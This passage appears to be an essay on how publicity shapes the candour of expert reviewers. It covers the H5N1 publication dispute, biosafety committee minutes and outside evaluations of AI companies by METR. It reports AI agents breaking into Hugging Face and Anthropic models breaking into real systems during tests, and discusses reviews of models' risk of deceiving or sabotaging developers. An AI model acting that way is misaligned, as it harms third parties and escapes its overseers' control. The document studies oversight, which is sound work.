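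In December the board recommended that the journals leave out parts of both papers, because it feared bioterrorism and an accidental release of the viruses (CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012)). It met in private on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions and changed its advice. MDedge reports that the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, the board advised publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, but it also wanted clarifications.

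The people involved explained the reversal differently. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had sponsored both studies, had asked the board to reconsider after new data persuaded a World Health Organization meeting to support publication. Kawaoka believed that members now understood better how the work could help public health. But Michael Osterholm, a flu expert on the board, thought officials had arranged the result. In a letter of 12 April to Amy Patterson, the official to whom the board reported, he called the information presented to members "one-sided". In one of his examples, reported by CTV News, members heard that the papers would help scientists watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, but nobody briefed them on the state of existing surveillance. Patterson denied that the meeting had been mishandled (CityNews (2012)).

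The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized* reports that Osterholm had voted against publishing Fouchier's findings in full but in favour of publishing the other paper. He therefore did not oppose publication in general, though he was complaining about a vote he had lost.

The six votes against show that meeting in private did not stop members from dissenting, even though the sponsoring agency hoped for a different answer. The reversal shows that a board can abandon advice it has already made public. But because that advice came from the board as a whole, abandoning it may have been easier than it would have been for a member to back away from their own arguments in a transcript.

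Osterholm complained about what members heard, and candour would not have solved that problem. Eighteen people can say what they think and still reach a poor decision if somebody has chosen the evidence badly. Outsiders could read the board's collective view in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), but they could not easily judge whether the briefings had been balanced. Officials could have published the agenda and the list of speakers, apart from any classified briefings, without revealing what members said.

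The public learned of the objection only because an anonymous source leaked the letter to *Nature* (Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*). Osterholm had copied it to the whole board and its staff, so he had little reason to expect it to stay secret. The letter also revealed information from the closed session. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* quotes him as writing that Fouchier had found a further mutation that let the virus spread between ferrets without the repeated passage used before. He did not identify the mutation in the quoted text, but a reader who wanted to repeat the work would have learned that a shorter route existed. Reviewers of dangerous research may find it hard to explain a serious doubt in public without revealing some of what makes the research dangerous.

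### Biosafety minutes online

Universities review more routine and generally much less dangerous work through *institutional biosafety committees*, which approve local experiments with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) changed the publicity rules for these committees in 2025. It now expects institutions to post minutes online for meetings held from 1 June that year, after members approve them and staff make any permitted redactions. NIH also publishes the name and role of each committee member.

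Institutions already had to give minutes to anyone who asked, and they still do for meetings held before the reform. The reform therefore made records that were already public easier to find, much as the online profiles did for delegates in Vietnam. It also limits what committees can conceal. UCLA tells its researchers that redactions may not cover the name of the scientist in charge of a project. At a meeting on 2 June 2025, committee members at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (2025) heard that they could redact a project's title only to protect trade secrets, patent secrets, campus security or national security.

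The posted minutes may reveal little about the discussion. At Nova Southeastern University (2025), the committee renewed a project on a nebulised treatment by five votes to none. Under discussion, the minutes note only that one member had not yet arrived to vote. The committee may have had nothing to discuss, since this was an annual renewal, or the minute-taker may have left the discussion out. Unanimous totals do show how each member voted, because the minutes also list who attended.

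Researchers could use the change as a natural experiment by requesting minutes from before June 2025 and comparing them with the posted ones. They could count questions, conditions attached to approvals, and projects sent back for more work. The last two would be the most useful, because a committee has to record them for its decision to take effect, whereas a secretary worried about publication can shorten the summary of a discussion even if members said just as much. Universities that already posted their minutes could serve as a comparison group, if there are enough of them. Such a study would still miss doubts that members raised with the biosafety officer before the meeting.

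### Who reviews AI systems

Biosafety committees and drug panels work under rules that the scientist or company under review cannot change, but outside reviewers of AI systems mostly work under terms they have agreed with the company. The best-documented examples involve METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and does not accept payment for its assessments.

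METR published three reviews in the second half of 2026 under different terms. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research itself, and was part of a wider investigation of how fast Anthropic is progressing.

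| | Hugging Face incident (August) | Misalignment (October) | Automated research (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Access | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, conversations with nine researchers | The internal version of the risk report | A private version of the risk report, internal data, staff interviews |
| Named authors | Yes | Yes | No, only METR |
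| Company's powers | Choose the dates, agree the questions, redact non-public information | Veto publication, redact anything | Redact non-public information |
| What it removed | Some quantities and most of the verbatim AI reasoning | Nothing | Some findings that mattered to METR's conclusions |

The right to redact mattered most in November. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR acknowledged that the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. METR's terms allowed it to tell this to readers, who might otherwise have assumed that the published evidence was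 all METR had relied on.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, members of METR's team also disagreed among themselves. Readers learned that the team disagreed, but not who held which view, as with the FOMC's minutes.

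An earlier review was more critical. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) replied that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion, because the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR wrote an updated review, published both versions, and told readers to rely on the original. Publishing both is a simple way to stop a company's response from quietly replacing the reviewer's first judgment.

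### Company staff, governments and auditors

A company's own safety staff see the most of its work, but they also depend on it most. Some of their reviews are public and signed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) appeared with an internal review by two named colleagues and an external one by METR. But staff may save their harshest criticism until they leave. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes his statement and adds that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they may have made colleagues more careful about what they said.

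Government institutes also test models before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes tests of one company's model by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator. Both evaluators could publish independently after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. The company also published its own summary of their main findings. The UK institute has since published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during its own cyber tests.

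An Illinois law signed in July will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The summaries could show whether a company followed its own safety rules without disclosing what the auditors argued about.

California instead protects employees who report danger. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, prohibits large developers from retaliating against safety staff who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic risk. These developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting. The law encourages candour towards people who can act on a warning, whether or not the warning is published, but it covers employees and so does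 little for an outside evaluator who fears losing access.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting *embedded evaluators*, outside reviewers who work inside the company with continuing access, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. McCandlish described METR's November investigation as separate from this commitment. Continuing access should let evaluators notice problems a company has not thought to mention. But evaluators will also work alongside the people they are assessing, and may come to care what those people think of them.

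### When a confidential audience is enough

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. It had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff collecting transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

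This looks like the discipline effect, since people prepared more thoroughly when somebody else was about to check their work. But a small group of experts did the checking, and Anthropic did not have to publish the raw transcripts. Lerner and Tetlock's review of accountability experiments found that informed audiences who care about accuracy encourage the most careful thinking. Companies may therefore get much of the benefit of scrutiny before anything becomes public. Publishing the result still matters, because otherwise a company could ignore what the experts found.

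### Where the earlier findings would mislead

The most detailed evidence from a real committee comes from the FOMC. Once members knew that transcripts would eventually be published, newcomers asked fewer questions and cited more data, relative to veterans. This finding is probably a poor guide, in several ways, to how reviewers of AI systems or dangerous viruses would behave.

#### Dependence on the company

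No bank or business could remove an FOMC member for an unwelcome remark, but an AI company may not invite back an evaluator who embarrasses it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

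The company under review also reads a confidential report, but a harsh report harms it more if it is public. The FOMC results therefore probably understate how much publication softens an evaluator's wording. Scientific reviewers who sign their reports are a closer comparison, because an author they criticise can retaliate. Some trials found that these reviewers made more favourable recommendations than anonymous ones.

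It is hard to tell from the published reviews whether reviewers softened their criticism. In both of its reviews on automated research, METR criticised Anthropic's case or its position on a threshold while agreeing that the risk was low. An honest reviewer would write this if Anthropic was right about the risk, but a reviewer might also write it to preserve a relationship. A legal right of access would reduce the problem. The Illinois audits will only partly reduce it, because developers will commission them and an auditor may want to be hired again.

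#### Doubts about one's own competence

The three reviewers who all reported "safe" conformed because they did not know whether their own analyses were any good. Such uncertainty is realistic in a young field. Wijk and colleagues had so much material to analyse that they relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. Members of the biosecurity board knew a great deal about infectious disease, but that didn't make them good judges of what a terrorist might attempt.

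The average change across the FOMC therefore likely understates how much reviewers would conform, and the results for newcomers are probably a better guide. It is less clear which view reviewers would conform to. A company expects to hear that its model is safe enough, while METR's donors presumably support it because they take the dangers seriously. If an evaluator cares more about the donors, publicity could push her towards a more alarming assessment.

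#### Whether anybody finds out who was right

FOMC members know that readers of the transcripts will also know what happened to the economy. A safety reviewer gets much less feedback. Suppose one reviewer thinks a release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and another thinks it has a 10% chance. If five such releases pass without incident, the evidence favours the first reviewer's estimate by only (0.99 / 0.90)⁵, or 1.6 to 1. It would take 32 uneventful releases to reach odds of 20 to 1. If the company cancels the release, there is no outcome to test either estimate against.

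In Prat's model, the fear of being proved wrong restrains conformity, so the FOMC results again probably understate the problem. They also make delayed disclosure look more useful than it would be for these reviews, since a reader five years later may be no better able to judge the reviewer.

Users soon discover some of what a model can do, so a reviewer who says that it cannot automate a researcher's job may be proved wrong in public within months. METR relied partly on evidence from users when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. A claim that the model is unlikely to deceive its developers is harder to check, and the reviewer who makes it may never learn whether it was right.

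#### Measurements and judgements

Some results in an AI review are measurements that another evaluator with the same access could repeat, such as a test score or the number of agents that joined an attack. Reviewers have little room to slant these results, and an audience gives them a good reason to check their work. The experiments on committees therefore probably overstate how much less candid reviewers would be about such results in public.

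Reviewers use judgement in deciding what to measure and what the results mean. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack. METR has called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). A reviewer can answer the agreed questions candidly even when the most important doubt falls outside them. A study of how publicity affects a review would therefore have to examine how the parties chose its scope as well as the final text.

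#### False alarms and missed dangers

Readers of FOMC transcripts can blame a member for wanting rates too high or too low. Blame in a safety review may be much more lopsided. Suppose a reviewer expects ten times as much blame for missing a danger as for raising a false alarm. If she wants only to avoid blame, she should warn whenever

10 · p > 1 · (1 − p)

where p is her estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous. She therefore warns whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If false alarms attract ten times as much blame as missed dangers, she keeps quiet unless p is above 91%.

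Publicity can change the pressures on a reviewer. In a confidential review, her main audience is a company that loses money when she delays a product, but in a public one she also has to consider that newspapers could name her after a disaster. Publicity might therefore make a safety reviewer more willing to object, whereas the FOMC finding was that members moved closer to the chair. Some of the additional objections would be candid ones that she would otherwise have suppressed, and others would be defensive warnings that she does not believe. Researchers could not tell from the number of warnings alone which kind had increased.

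#### Hazardous content

The FOMC can publish nearly everything its members said because old remarks about interest rates are harmless. A complete account of why a virus is dangerous may help somebody make it, and that danger may not fade in five years. McCandlish gave a similar reason for Anthropic's redactions, saying that details of what was speeding up its research could help others go faster. He also said the details were commercially sensitive.

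Reviewers in a public session would have to withhold dangerous details even if they didn't care about their reputations, so the earlier studies understate what a fully public review would lose. The studies may also overstate what it would gain, because the discipline effect depends on readers being able to check an argument, which they can't do when its main evidence is missing.

A company that can withhold dangerous information from a published report can also withhold information because it is embarrassing. METR has tried to address this by reading the unredacted text and telling readers whether the cuts are reasonable. In its review of a report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) considered how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material was important.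 This works only if readers trust METR, so METR's dependence on the company is a problem here too.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers could test these predictions by running reviews under different disclosure rules. They would need cases where they know the right answer but the reviewers do not, such as designs with planted faults or disguised records of older AI models whose abilities have since become clear. Each reviewer would read the evidence alone, write down the probability that the system is dangerous, and list her doubts. The researchers would seal these answers so that no colleague, employer or company could see them.

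They would then assign panels at random to one of three rules:

- *Confidential:* nobody outside the panel and the research team learns who said what.
- *Delayed:* a full transcript with names appears after five years.
- *Named public:* a full transcript with names appears immediately.

After the discussion, reviewers would give a second sealed probability, which would help researchers distinguish those who had misstated their views from those who had changed their minds. Researchers could also check how many of the doubts on each reviewer's list were raised in the meeting, to detect withholding that a single probability would not reveal. They could ask about conversations outside the meeting to find out whether candid discussion had moved there.

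The main outcome would be the gap between what each reviewer told the panel and her first sealed answer. The number of reviewers needed under each rule is

n = 2 · (z₁ + z₂)² · σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gap and δ is the smallest difference between two rules that the study should detect. For a 5% significance level z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's *power*) z₂ is 0.84. If σ is 15 percentage points and δ is 5,

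n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 5² = 2 × 7.84 × 9 ≈ 141

The study would therefore need about 423 reviewers, or 141 for each of the three rules. Comparing every pair of rules gives three chances of a false positive, and correcting for this by dividing the 5% significance level by three raises the number to about 188 per rule, or 564 in all. Even without that correction, a standard deviation of 20 points instead of the assumed 15 would raise the number from 141 to 251 per rule, so a small pilot study should come first to estimate the standard deviation.

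Using each reviewer twice would save many people. If every reviewer judged one case under each of two rules, her personal habits, such as always sounding cautious, would largely cancel out. The total number of reviewers would be

N = 2 · (z₁ + z₂)² · σ² · (1 − ρ) / δ² ≈ 141 × (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between a reviewer's gaps in the two cases. Two separate groups would need 282 people. With no correlation, using everyone twice would need 141, and with a correlation of 0.5 it would need about 71, a saving of three-quarters. The cases would have to differ, and half the reviewers should start with each rule. Even so, someone who has just been through a public review might stay guarded in a confidential one, which would hide part of the effect.

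These figures treat reviewers as independent, but people on the same panel influence one another. With panels of seven and a correlation of 0.1 between members' gaps, the sample would have to be 1.6 times as large (1 + 6 × 0.1). The basic design would then need about 226 reviewers, or 33 panels, under each rule, and 99 panels altogether.

The average gap could also be misleading. It would be zero if publicity made half the reviewers overstate the danger by 10 points and the other half understate it by 10. The researchers should therefore also compare the size of the gaps regardless of direction, and record whether each panel reached the right answer. Some panels should skip the first sealed judgement so that the researchers can check whether writing it down changes the discussion.

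The study couldn't safely use hazardous material in the named public arm, so it would leave the problem of handling such material untested. It would also need a stand-in for reviewers' dependence on a company, perhaps by letting each system's developer choose which reviewers to invite to a later, paid review. Recruitment would probably be easier in biology than in AI, because universities across the United States already have biosafety committees whose members regularly review experiments together.
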